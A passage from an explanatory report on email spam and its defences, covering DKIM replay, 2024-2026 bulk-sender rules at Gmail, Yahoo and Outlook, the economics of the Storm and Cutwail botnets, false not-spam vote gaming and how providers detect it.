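Spammers also used webmail accounts to cast false votes for their own mail. Others stole established accounts and wrote to the owners' contacts. Filters relied heavily on the rule that friends do not send each other spam, and Hearn recalled that mass hijackings broke this rule completely for a time. Google said that its countermeasures had reduced the number of compromised accounts by 99.7% since 2011. *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) reported that, in Virus Bulletin's collections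 of supposedly legitimate mail over eight months, about 1 in 115 messages from Yahoo was spam, compared with 1 in 325 from Hotmail and fewer than 1 in 4,800 from Gmail. Most of this spam came from stolen accounts. The comparison supports the view that Gmail had fewer stolen accounts than its rivals, but it doesn't test the 99.7% figure, which concerns a change over time.

A spammer can also keep each account's volume low. Levine (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, estimated that advertisers who spammed him from throwaway accounts at large providers sent at most 1,000 messages at a time, because the accounts allowed no more. At Hearn's 2014 price of about ten cents per Gmail account, 1,000 messages would cost about a hundredth of a cent each. The sending limits therefore slow a spammer down but add little to the cost of each message.

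Replay avoids even the service's limit on outgoing mail, because the service sends only one message. A spammer can send that message from a reputable service to an address they control, then resend the signed copy from other machines to millions of people. This works because a DKIM signature covers the contents of a message but not the envelope, which contains the delivery address. If the spammer leaves the signed parts unchanged, every copy has a valid signature from the reputable domain, and passes DMARC if that domain is also in the From line. Receivers can look for many copies of one signature or distrust old signatures, but mailing lists and forwarding services also legitimately resend signed messages.

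### Rules for bulk senders, 2024 to 2026

For twenty years authentication was largely voluntary. Google first required some form of authentication for every message sent to Gmail, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users then fell by 75%. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses.

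Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required all senders to use SPF or DKIM, encrypt the connection, and have matching DNS records for the sending machine. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record (its policy can be "none"), and ensure that at least one authenticated domain matches the From line. Marketing mail must also let recipients unsubscribe with one click.

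Google tells senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For someone sending 5,000 messages a day, those limits are 5 and 15 reports. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that a domain that reaches the bulk threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. Google introduced enforcement gradually and tightened it in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Mail that fails the authentication rules may bounce or go to the spam folder. Mail from senders above 0.3% is less likely to reach the inbox, and those senders cannot get help with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

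Yahoo also introduced bulk-sender requirements in 2024 but was less exact about who they covered. Mailgun, which sells email services, quoted Yahoo's Marcel Becker as saying that any organization that regularly sends mass mailings should consider itself a bulk sender.

Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* set similar authentication requirements from 5 May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts. According to the page, failing messages go to the junk folder and may later be rejected. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quoted an announcement that Microsoft would instead reject them, so that neither sender nor recipient would wonder why a message was in the junk folder.

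Google reported large effects, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, with 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. Valimail sells DMARC services, and nobody outside Google can check the numbers. They also measure compliance more than spam. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when a newsletter or a spammer begins signing its mail, even if the amount of spam stays the same. For comparison, Kumaran said that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year.

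### Do the rules shut out small senders?

Lopp, who spent a decade at an email marketing company, argues that judging senders by reputation has ended email as an open system. He writes that five companies now serve over 90% of users. By his account, nobody can run their own mail server, at home or in a data centre, because spam from a neighbouring address or a single mistake eventually gets the server's address banned. Senders therefore have to pay an established service. His former employer hired specialists to maintain relationships with internet providers and blocklist operators, which a small sender could not afford.

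The written rules alone do not support so strong a conclusion. The strictest ones apply only to bulk senders, and Google's advice covers people who manage their own mail. Setting up SPF or DKIM takes some technical skill, but no payment to Google. Buchheit had made the providers' case in 2007, when some internet companies planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued that a good reputation system could deliver wanted mail reliably without making charities, mailing lists or start-ups pay.

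Reputation puts small senders at a greater disadvantage. Google acknowledges that one sender's behaviour affects everyone who shares its internet address, and it tells senders to start with low volumes and increase them slowly. Someone who sends only a few messages has little chance to build a good record. If one of 200 newsletter readers reports an issue as spam, the rate for that issue is 0.5%, above Google's limit. Errors can also be hard to resolve. In the comments on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one business said that Outlook.com had blocked important mail even though it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another commenter suggested that the domains might not match.

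Lopp gives no figures for how often legitimate mail from small servers fails to arrive, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that small services can at least filter their own incoming mail. A participant in *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), a discussion among mail engineers, said that a service for a few friends and family had recognized 90% of its incoming ham by the sending domain's reputation and passed only the rest to SpamAssassin. But this doesn't show whether Gmail would accept mail sent by the service.

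Lopp would have preferred to make sending mail require more resources. Hashcash, proposed in 1997, makes the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each recipient. Hashcash never spread, partly because a receiver who required it would have lost mail from everyone who had not yet adopted it. Hearn objected to charging for each message because companies and mailing lists send large amounts of mail that people want.

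Another possibility was to share reputation data openly. Buchheit hoped that Google would publish its scores, and Justin Mason of SpamAssassin commented on Buchheit's post that his project would love to use them. Google instead built Postmaster Tools, whose dashboards show senders ratings for their own domains and addresses. RepuScore would have let many organizations pool their records, but spammers could have joined under many names to praise each other and denounce legitimate senders. To limit this, its designers proposed giving less weight to reports from organizations with poor reputations and ignoring reports from organizations below a minimum score, which would again have made it harder for newcomers to influence the results.

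## How spam gangs worked and what they earned, 2006 to 2012

Lowd and Meek imagined a spammer who sent thousands of test messages to learn which words a filter trusted, and Nelson and colleagues considered one who corrupted the filter's training mail. Two groups of researchers later observed large spam operations from the inside. In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues studied about ten months of campaigns by Storm, a botnet that appeared in 2006 and went inactive in September 2008. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues examined 16 servers that belonged to the operators of Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of all spam at its peak in May 2009. Hosting companies gave the researchers access in August 2010, after the researchers reported what the servers were doing.

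### Addresses, machines and shops

A campaign needed a list of addresses, a message, machines to send it from and something to sell. Spammers could buy most of this on Spamdot.biz, a private forum with 1,929 members, which Stone-Gross and colleagues copied. A million addresses cost $25 to $50. Addresses at free services such as Gmail and Hotmail sold for about half as much as others, probably because those services had better filters.

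Storm also collected email addresses from the computers it infected. To find out whether its operators used them, Kreibich and colleagues added 87,846 invented addresses to the lists that infected machines sent back. Five days later, some began to appear among the targets of a campaign for an online pharmacy.

Many spammers rented a botnet instead of building one. Clients of the Cutwail botnet got a website for designing campaigns, an instruction manual and a support team. One client advertised only Russian real estate, while several others sent phishing messages.

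Spammers who advertised goods rarely handled them. They worked for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammer a commission on each sale. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, puts the usual commission at 30% to 50%. Storm's pharmacy spam apparently advertised shops in a programme called SpamIt, which paid 40%. The evidence is that some of the lists of links Storm sent to its machines contained, by mistake, an error page with SpamIt's copyright notice.

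### Filling in the blanks

Storm's control servers sent each infected machine a template, several lists of text called dictionaries, and about 1,000 addresses. The machine wrote a different message to each address by filling the blanks in the template with random dictionary entries. One dictionary had 107 phrases, such as "10 Mistakes All Men Make!", and another had 22,494 names. A template with one blank for a phrase and one for a name could produce about 2.4 million different messages.

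Some dictionaries supplied only padding. One template for a stock scam filled 42 of its 50 blanks with random words and scraps of text, including "A part of The New York Times Company." Such padding resembles the passive attacks that researchers had tested in the laboratory.

The rest of the message changed little. Over 241 days, the pharmacy campaign used 69,902 distinct templates but only ten message bodies. Nearly all the variation between templates was in an identification number in the headers. Storm's image spam was even cruder, since every recipient got the same picture until the operators supplied a new one.

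Links changed much more often. The pharmacy campaign used 557 domains, for an average of 5.6 days each. Half of them were already on a blocklist when the researchers first saw Storm use them.

### What the operators tested

Cutwail's operators tested messages against a filter before sending them. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin and automatically checked every new template with it. The client could then adjust the template until it passed, as Graham had anticipated in 2003.

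The method follows the same basic loop as an active good-word attack. However, the copy of SpamAssassin on the server was separate from the recipients' filters. It had not learned from their mail, and testing against it could not show how a receiving server would treat the infected machine that sent the message. A template that passed had mainly avoided SpamAssassin's general rules. Stone-Gross and colleagues reported no automated search for good words.

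Storm's operators may have tested their spam on real mail services. Kreibich and colleagues found nine campaigns that each went to at most a tenth as many addresses as any of the rest, and believed they were meant to show how much spam got through. All nine used a numbered template slot that no other campaign used. Such testing is closer to an active attack, but nine small campaigns in almost a year look more like occasional checks than a search for the best words, which took Lowd and Meek thousands of tests.

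Cutwail's operators monitored blocklists much more closely. Each infected machine regularly checked whether its address was listed and reported the result. About 13% of machines were on at least one list within an hour of coming online, 75% within six hours and 90% within about 18 hours. Machines that were not yet listed sold for more on the forum.

According to the servers' records, mail servers accepted only 30.3% of some 1.7 trillion attempted deliveries. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures and blocklists 16.9%. Only 3.5% of the failures came with a notice that the content looked like spam. That figure understates the effect of content filters, because many services accept a message and then put it in the spam folder without telling the sender.

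### From 350 million messages to 28 orders

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam led to a sale by taking over a small part of Storm's traffic. They ran eight infected computers that relayed instructions from the control servers to the machines that sent the spam, and they replaced the links in those instructions with links to their own harmless copies of the advertised sites. Nobody received extra spam because of the experiment.

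The researchers' copy of the pharmacy site let visitors fill a shopping basket but returned an error at checkout. The researchers counted each checkout attempt as a sale, although they could not know whether the customer would have completed the purchase. They excluded visits by automated programs, such as those security companies use to inspect links in spam.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March and April 2008 | Number | Share of messages |
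|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The Storm botnet's spam produced one order for every 12.4 million messages. Its success rate was higher when the aim was to add new machines to the botnet. In a campaign that offered a fake electronic postcard, one person ran the program on the linked site for every 265,000 messages.

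Kanich and colleagues could not measure how many messages reached inboxes overall, but they had test accounts at three large webmail services. Of every million pharmacy messages sent to these accounts, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 1,310 per million.

If every recipient had been as well protected as the Gmail accounts, only about 23,700 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox. The shop had 10,522 visits, so almost one in two of those messages would have had to attract a visitor. It is much more likely that most visitors had weaker filters, although some may have followed links from their spam folders. The researchers also found many smaller domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

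### Profit per million messages

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 for every million messages sent. At SpamIt's 40% commission, the spammer would have kept $3.14. Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate that hiring someone else to send spam cost just under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who did that would have lost about $77 per million.

Renting a whole botnet was far cheaper. On Spamdot.biz, $10,000 a month bought the capacity to send 100 million messages a day, or $3.33 per million if the client used all of it. That price is from about two years after the pharmacy campaign, but it suggests the campaign would have roughly broken even on a rented botnet. Storm's owners probably ran the campaign themselves and paid no rent.

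The effect of better filtering depends on how much spam was already getting through:

profit per million = 1,000,000 × (1 − b) × r × m − c

In this calculation, b is the share of messages that never reach an inbox, r is the number of orders per message that reaches one, m is the commission per order, and c is the cost of sending a million messages. Suppose b was 99% in Storm's campaign, so that 10,000 of every million messages reached an inbox. Then r is about 1 in 124,000, and m is $39. The table shows what happens when only b changes.

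| Share blocked | Commission per million sent | Profit on a rented botnet ($3.33) | Profit when paying $80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | $12.58 | $9.24 | −$67.42 |
| 98% | $6.29 | $2.95 | −$73.71 |
| 99% | $3.14 | −$0.19 | −$76.86 |
| 99.5% | $1.57 | −$1.76 | −$78.43 |

Raising the share of spam blocked from 98% to 99% halves the spammer's income, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%. Small improvements to an already good filter can therefore make a campaign unprofitable if enough recipients have such a filter.

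These figures are rough because they depend on only 28 orders. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could easily be a third lower or 40% higher. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which implies total sales of about $9,500 per day while the campaign was active, or $3.5 million a year if it never stopped. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that Cutwail's operators had made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million since June 2009 by sending spam for others.

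### Three banks behind most of the sales

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

A single sale could be spread across five countries. One Viagra advertisement led to a shop whose domain came from a Russian registrar, with its web server in Brazil and its payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

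Servers and domains were easy to replace, because there were thousands of hosting companies and many domains cost less than a dollar in bulk. Banks were much scarcer. The researchers got payment details for 76 of their purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks according to the paper's text, or 14 according to its table. When shops are weighted by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, and one of these, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

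A shop that lost its bank had to find another that would accept such risky business, pay setup fees, and satisfy the bank, a payment processor and the card network. It also needed Visa or Mastercard to reach most Western customers. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that stopping payments would do more damage than taking down domains or servers. But they had not tried it, and they calculated their figures by assuming that all shops in a programme used the same bank, which nearly all their test purchases supported. Stopping payments would not have affected phishing and malware campaigns, which did not need to accept cards.

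### What the McColo shutdown achieved

The disconnection of McColo, a hosting company in California, had already shown how quickly spammers could replace their servers. McColo housed the control servers of six major botnets. On 11 November 2008 its two internet providers cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. The infected computers kept running but no longer received instructions.

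Reports of the immediate fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, measured a fall of about 60% in attempted deliveries. It thought the lowest figures probably came from mail services that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of the botnets' messages.

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After the shutdown, spam fell sharply while legitimate mail stayed about the same. The provider had rejected as many as 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, but rejected only about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of spam than they had before.

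The fall in spam lasted between about twelve weeks and four months, depending on the source. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reported that spam had doubled from its lowest point within weeks, but was still at about 40% of its September level. The German company eleven said in a press release, carried by Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009), that volumes were back to normal in the first week of February. According to eWeek, Symantec's MessageLabs also dated the recovery to February, while Google put it in the second half of March.

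Cutwail lost servers in the McColo shutdown too, but reached its peak six months later. It survived the closure of another hosting company in 2009 and an attempted takedown in early 2010 that reduced spam for several weeks.

### Why simple variation was enough

Kreibich and colleagues concluded that spammers operated on a huge scale without needing truly sophisticated methods. A botnet that sent billions of messages could easily have sent even 60,000 tests, so the number of tests needed does not explain why the spammers didn't use a systematic word search.

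More likely, a good word list would have solved only a small part of the spammers' problem. Mail servers refused about three quarters of Storm's pharmacy spam before an inbox filter could score it, and Gmail's reputation system could reject a sender whatever the message contained. Words found by testing one filter might also fail against another, or stop working after retraining. Random dictionary entries cost nothing to use, made exact fingerprints useless everywhere, and were good enough for the poorly protected inboxes that probably produced most of the sales. Spending on fresh machines, new domains and valid addresses helped against many mail services at once. Cutwail's most successful clients had lists of valid addresses that no other client was using.

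These gangs had even less reason to poison filters. A dictionary attack needs very long messages, and if it led someone to turn off a filter, every competing spammer would benefit too. False not-spam votes from webmail accounts were more attractive because they directly helped the spammer who cast them.

Subtler attacks may also have succeeded unnoticed. An operator could have tested words from private webmail accounts and put the best ones in a dictionary, where they would have looked like any other padding. Stone-Gross and colleagues also had only half to two thirds of Cutwail's active control servers. Someone attacking a single company would have had no reason to rent a botnet, so studies of botnets provide very little evidence about focused attacks. They are better evidence about mass advertising, where the researchers could see the templates and count the messages.

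## False not-spam votes and malicious spam reports, from 2005

Nelson and colleagues assumed that poisoned messages would always be correctly labeled as spam in the training mail. A spammer with accounts at a webmail service can also supply false labels by reporting messages in those accounts' spam folders as legitimate. There is much better evidence that spammers used this technique, called vote gaming, than that they used dictionary attacks.

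### How clicks become labels

Webmail users can click "this is spam" on a message in the inbox or "not spam" on a message in the spam folder. The provider can use each report to label the message and all similar copies, to adjust the sender's reputation, or to train the content filter. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, found the copies using a signature that stays the same when a spammer changes small details, so one report could apply to a whole campaign.

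A not-spam vote carries unusual weight because few other votes offset it. Once a filter starts sending a campaign to the spam folder, few people see it, so spam reports nearly stop. The campaign can then receive only not-spam votes, and honest ones are rare. The provider can't ignore not-spam votes, because they are one of the few ways it learns about false positives.

Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a message, and the filter delivers 10,000 to inboxes and puts 990,000 in spam folders. If 1% of the people who receive it in their inbox report it, the filter gets 100 spam reports. If one in 100,000 of the others mistakenly marks it "not spam", the filter also gets about 10 not-spam votes. The spammer then has 500 controlled accounts vote "not spam". These false voters are 0.05% of the recipients, but 84% of the votes now favour the message.

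### Microsoft's suit against Boris Mizhen

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man, Boris Mizhen, and several others. Its central allegation, described in Scarrow (2010), *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, was that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. Microsoft also accused them of abusing two of its free services, which handled spam reports and gave bulk senders data about their mail. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, the defendants included DeCaptcher.com, a site that sold solutions to the picture puzzles used at sign-up.

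The complaint alleged that the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of their junk folders, as MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reported. An associate of Mizhen then contacted Microsoft and cited the statistics as proof that people wanted the mail. Microsoft believed him and unblocked the mail. The false votes therefore fooled the staff who handled complaints, whatever effect the votes had on the filter.

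These are Microsoft's claims, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. He had settled an earlier Microsoft suit, filed in 2003, by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users.

If the figures are right, a limit on each account's votes would not have worked. Two million accounts casting 200,000 votes a day average one vote each every ten days, and many honest users mark mail as not spam more often than that.

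### Finding accounts that vote together

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) coined the term "vote gaming" and measured the practice in four months of votes from a large webmail provider. In their model, a spammer uses bots to control many stolen webmail accounts, which send spam and vote "not spam" on spam from elsewhere. These votes keep the sending machines' reputations high, so each machine can send spam for longer before the provider blocks it.

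The remedy was to look for groups of accounts instead of individual suspicious ones. A spammer needs many votes for each sending machine but has a limited number of accounts, so the same accounts keep voting for the same machines. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, argued more generally that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network, which makes coordination hard to hide.

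An example much simpler than the researchers' algorithm shows how this works. The table shows which sending addresses, numbered 1 to 6, each of seven accounts voted "not spam" in one week.

| Account | Sending addresses it voted for |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 |
| E | 5 |
| F | 5 |
| G | 4, 6 |

No account voted more than three times, so a limit of five votes a week would catch none of them. The provider can instead proceed as follows:

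1. Draw a graph with a point for each account.
2. For each pair of accounts, count the sending addresses that both voted for.
3. Join two accounts with a line if they have at least two addresses in common.
4. Treat each set of joined accounts as a group, and examine the large groups.

Every pair among A, B, C and D has two addresses in common, so these four form a group. E and F share only one address, perhaps because they both marked the same club newsletter as not spam. G shares only address 4 with A, B and C, and may have marked a spam message as not spam by mistake. If one common address were enough, E and F would form a group of their own and G would join the spammer's accounts.

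A spammer can avoid detection by using each account to vote for only one sending address, but this takes more accounts. Casting 500 votes for each of 1,000 addresses would take 500,000 accounts if each voted once, or 100,000 if each voted five times. At Hearn's 2014 price of $10 per thousand Hotmail accounts, the accounts would cost $5,000 instead of $1,000.

Ramachandran and colleagues detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They judged the method nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for accounts that sent spam. The result shows that vote gaming was common at one provider by 2011, but not how much extra spam reached inboxes because of it.

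### Where the accounts came from

Spammers could get accounts in these numbers because botnets opened them automatically. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2009) dated the first reports of this to the summer of 2007. It analysed two months of Hotmail logs covering more than 500 million users and found over 26 million bot-created accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.44%.

Their system worked in two stages. The first looked for internet addresses where new accounts suddenly jumped above a moving average of past sign-ups. This stage alone found over 20 million accounts. A spammer who opens accounts more slowly can avoid this check, but then has fewer accounts and must reuse each one more often.

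The second stage was designed to detect that reuse. On an average day, bot accounts in use outnumbered infected computers by about 50 to 1, so many accounts had to log in from the same machine. Infected machines also came and went, so an account would appear on several machines over time. Zhao and colleagues joined two accounts in a graph if both had logged in from enough of the same networks. They counted networks instead of individual addresses because one provider's customers often use several of its addresses in turn.

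A result from the mathematics of random graphs explains why the spammer's accounts stand out. Take n accounts and join each pair with probability p, so that each account has on average

d = n × p

neighbours. If d is below 1, the graph almost certainly contains only small groups. If d is above 1, a single giant group appears that includes a fixed share of all the accounts. With 10,000 accounts, raising p from 0.00005 to 0.0002 raises d from 0.5 to 2, and about 8,000 of the accounts then belong to one connected group. In the Hotmail data, known bot accounts were generally above this transition, while ordinary users seldom formed a group of more than 100.

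Zhao and colleagues looked for accounts that sent spam, and they did not count votes. But they mentioned anecdotal evidence that some bot accounts had begun to receive and read mail to look more like real users.

Stolen accounts are harder to recognize because they have a genuine history and their owners may still be using them. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2013), in *SocialWatch*, examined who wrote to whom in a sample of Hotmail data from October 2007 to April 2010. They found 56.85 million accounts that attackers had created and 1.95 million that they had hijacked. A real user's contacts usually include friends or colleagues who also write to one another, so one clue to a hijacked account was that the people it wrote to had no connections with each other. This clue would not expose an account that a spammer used only for voting.

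About 0.75% of the accounts attributed to attackers belonged to legitimate users, more than 400,000 people. Closing all the accounts would do considerable harm, but a provider could stop counting their votes and most of the owners would never notice.

### The attempts on Gmail in 2017 and 2018

The best public evidence from inside a provider after 2011 is a short passage by Google's Bursztein from May 2018. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. There were at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

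Bursztein called this "model skewing", because the attacker tries to move the boundary that the classifier learns between good and bad mail. He did not name the groups, give the number of votes, or report whether any attempt got more spam delivered. "At least four" counts only the attempts that Google noticed. An attack that used few votes and spread them widely would be the least likely to show up on a chart of not-spam reports.

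His account indicates that these groups thought the votes were worth the trouble eleven years after Taylor described Gmail's use of them. They may have been right, or they may have known as little about the votes' effect as everyone else outside Google.

### Protecting the training data

Bursztein recommended three safeguards for any classifier that learns from its users. The first is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional report from the same user less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, a user's total influence stays below twice that of their first report, however many they send.

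Such a limit does little against an attacker with a million accounts that each vote once. Limits on internet addresses are more useful. Suppose a spammer uses 500,000 accounts on 10,000 infected computers, the 50-to-1 ratio Zhao and colleagues found. A cap of ten training examples per address per day would reduce the spammer's contribution from 500,000 examples to 100,000. The cap would also discard honest votes from universities and mobile networks, where thousands of people may share an address.

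A provider can also compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one before releasing it. Both process the same live traffic, but only the old one decides where messages go. If the new classifier would deliver 3,000 messages that the old one blocked, and 2,600 of them advertise the same pharmacy, somebody should examine the votes behind the change. This resembles the RONI defence of Nelson and colleagues, but it tests a whole batch of training data at once, which takes far less computation than testing every message.

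Comparing only consecutive versions of a classifier can miss a gradual attack. An attacker might change 0.2% of the verdicts with each day's training, well below an alarm set at 1%, and so change about 6% in a month. A provider can catch this by also comparing the current classifier with an older one, although after a month many of the differences will reflect real changes in the mail.

Bursztein's last safeguard is a "golden dataset", a set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must classify correctly before release. Votes cannot corrupt it, because experts choose its contents. But it can only reveal damage to the kinds of mail it contains, so a spammer's votes for an entirely new campaign may go undetected.

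### Trusting some reporters more than others

A provider can also give more weight to users whose past reports proved correct. Vipul's Razor, released as free software in 1998, let people pool their spam reports. It became the basis of the commercial service Cloudmark, whose developers in 2005 described their system for rating reporters. By the time of Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, the service filtered mail for some 180 million people and was meant to recognize a new spam from the first few reports. According to Cloudmark's *White Papers*, the service rated each suspect message by the reputations of the people who had reported it, and adjusted those reputations by how well each person had identified unwanted mail in the past.

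Cloudmark published few details of its calculations, and Zheleva and colleagues set out to describe such a system fully. Theirs gave each campaign the score

score = Σ trust(u)

where the sum covers every sufficiently trusted user u who reported the campaign as spam. The filter blocks the campaign when the score passes a threshold, which they set as a percentage of the number of trusted users. Suppose there are 20,000 trusted users and the threshold is 0.05% of that number, or 10. Twelve reports from users with a trust level of 0.9 give a score of 10.8, which is enough to block the campaign. A thousand reports from new accounts that have not yet earned any trust add nothing.

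Users gain trust by agreeing with other trusted users, but the system rewards them at most once in a given period so that nobody can become trusted quickly. The system uses not-spam votes only to decide whose trust to lower. It does not subtract them from a campaign's score, so false votes cannot directly cancel honest spam reports.

The obvious attack is for spammers to report real spam accurately until their accounts are trusted, and then abuse that trust. Zheleva and colleagues tested the filter on real complaints from a large provider, and simulated attackers because the data contained none. They concluded that the damage would stay within reasonable limits unless an attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts.

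The 26 million bot accounts in the Hotmail logs were only about 5% of all users, but they could still have outnumbered the genuine users who voted regularly, because most people rarely or never vote. If 5% of Hotmail's genuine users had reported spam regularly, they would have numbered about 24 million. A spammer who had all the bot accounts report accurately for long enough could therefore have held a majority of the votes that counted, though those reports would have helped the filter catch other spammers' mail in the meantime.

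### Reporting a rival as spam

Attackers can use the same buttons against legitimate senders. Bursztein called this "feedback weaponization" and listed competition and revenge among the motives. He reproduced a post from a black-market forum on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. In his clearest public example, which didn't involve email, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to push it down the rankings.

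Attacking a small newsletter this way could cost very little. If the newsletter went to 5,000 Gmail users a day, a rival could push it to Google's 0.3% limit by subscribing 15 accounts and reporting every issue. At Hearn's price of $100 per thousand Gmail accounts, those 15 would cost $1.50. This assumes that Google counts every report equally, but a provider that rated its reporters would not. To attack a sender of a million messages a day, the rival would need about 3,000 accounts, and the subscriptions would be easier to spot.

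Providers have long required more than one complaint before acting. In *What if “This is spam” really isn't?*, Fastmail reassured users who had reported a message by accident that most providers look for multiple reports. In a 2009 network operators' discussion, one participant suggested that Yahoo could avoid nearly all the false positives he saw by waiting for a second complaint about the same source. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, answered that spammers would exploit such a rule by "horizontally scaling", or sending a little spam from each of many machines. He added that stray reports should not lead to blocks in any case.

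Requiring more reports before penalizing a sender protects innocent senders from careless or malicious reports, but it also lets every new spam machine send a few messages before any penalty applies. Bursztein advised providers not to let reports trigger penalties automatically, but to assess first whether the reports are authentic and then combine them with other evidence, such as the sender's record.

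He also warned against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake feedback. Attackers often add fake approval to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get an innocent party penalized. In the example with seven accounts, A, B, C and D could each also have voted for the club newsletter at address 5. A provider that blocked every address the group had voted for would then have blocked the newsletter.

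### When honest users disagree

Much bulk mail has no correct label, although defences against false votes assume that every message has one. Even the recipient may be unsure whether a message is spam. *Shades of Gray*, a study of mail that filters cannot clearly classify, cited a 2010 industry survey of people who had opened spam, 57% of whom said they had done so because they could not tell whether it was spam.

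Weighting votes by reporter reputation can make such disagreements worse. If users earn trust by agreeing with other trusted users, someone who wants mail that most reporters dislike will look unreliable, and the system will discount the votes of people whose mail it filters badly.

Political fundraising mail has turned this into a public dispute in the United States. Researchers at North Carolina State University signed up new accounts for mail from candidates in the 2020 elections. They reported in 2022 that Gmail had sent a far larger share of Republican candidates' mail than of Democratic candidates' mail to the spam folder, while Outlook and Yahoo had sent a larger share of the Democrats' mail there, by a smaller margin. In October 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, alleging that Gmail was deliberately diverting its mail. Google denied that it filtered by political affiliation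 and said its spam filters reflected what users did. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in August 2023 but allowed the committee to revise part of it.

The study is good evidence of a difference in treatment, but it could not identify the cause from outside. A filter that learns from users' votes can produce such a gap without anyone intending it. Suppose two campaigns each send 100,000 messages to willing subscribers, who report 0.1% of them as spam. One campaign also writes to 50,000 people on a purchased list, and 2% of those complain. Its overall complaint rate is then 0.73%, more than seven times the other's, and its willing subscribers may stop receiving its mail even though they like it as much as the other campaign's subscribers like theirs. Google's reply is consistent with this explanation, but it is an incomplete defence because a company that filters mail by users' votes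 is still responsible for how it counts them.

Partisans could also report the other side's mail as spam because they oppose it. Each would be a real person with one account and an ordinary history, so neither caps nor a search for bots would stop them. A provider could limit the damage by letting each user's votes mainly affect that user's own mail. Zheleva and colleagues acknowledged that people define spam differently, but thought that taking every individual's judgment into account might not be worthwhile for a large provider.

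## How the large mail providers rebuilt their filters, 2010 to 2026

Taylor's Gmail filter of 2006 examined a message's wording only when the sender's reputation didn't settle whether it was spam. Over the next decade the large providers added other kinds of evidence and had several systems assess the same message. In July 2015 Google announced a neural network intended to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail. In 2018 Bursztein listed Gmail's main components as a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and "a few other secret techniques".

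### One message through the layers

Google has never published the order or weight of Gmail's checks. Microsoft describes its filter for organizations, Defender for Office 365, in more detail. An attacker might rent a new server and register a new domain, then use them to send a company's accounts clerk a message that shows the finance director's name, asks the clerk to approve an invoice, and links to a fake sign-in page.

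1. **Connection.** The service looks up the reputation of the server's internet address and domain, and limits how fast one address can send. A new server has no bad record, so the message continues. Microsoft says that these checks were once critical but are now relatively simple to overcome.
2. **Sender.** SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass, because the attacker owns the domain. But the service also records whom each user normally writes to. The director's name belongs to a frequent contact and the address does not, which suggests impersonation.
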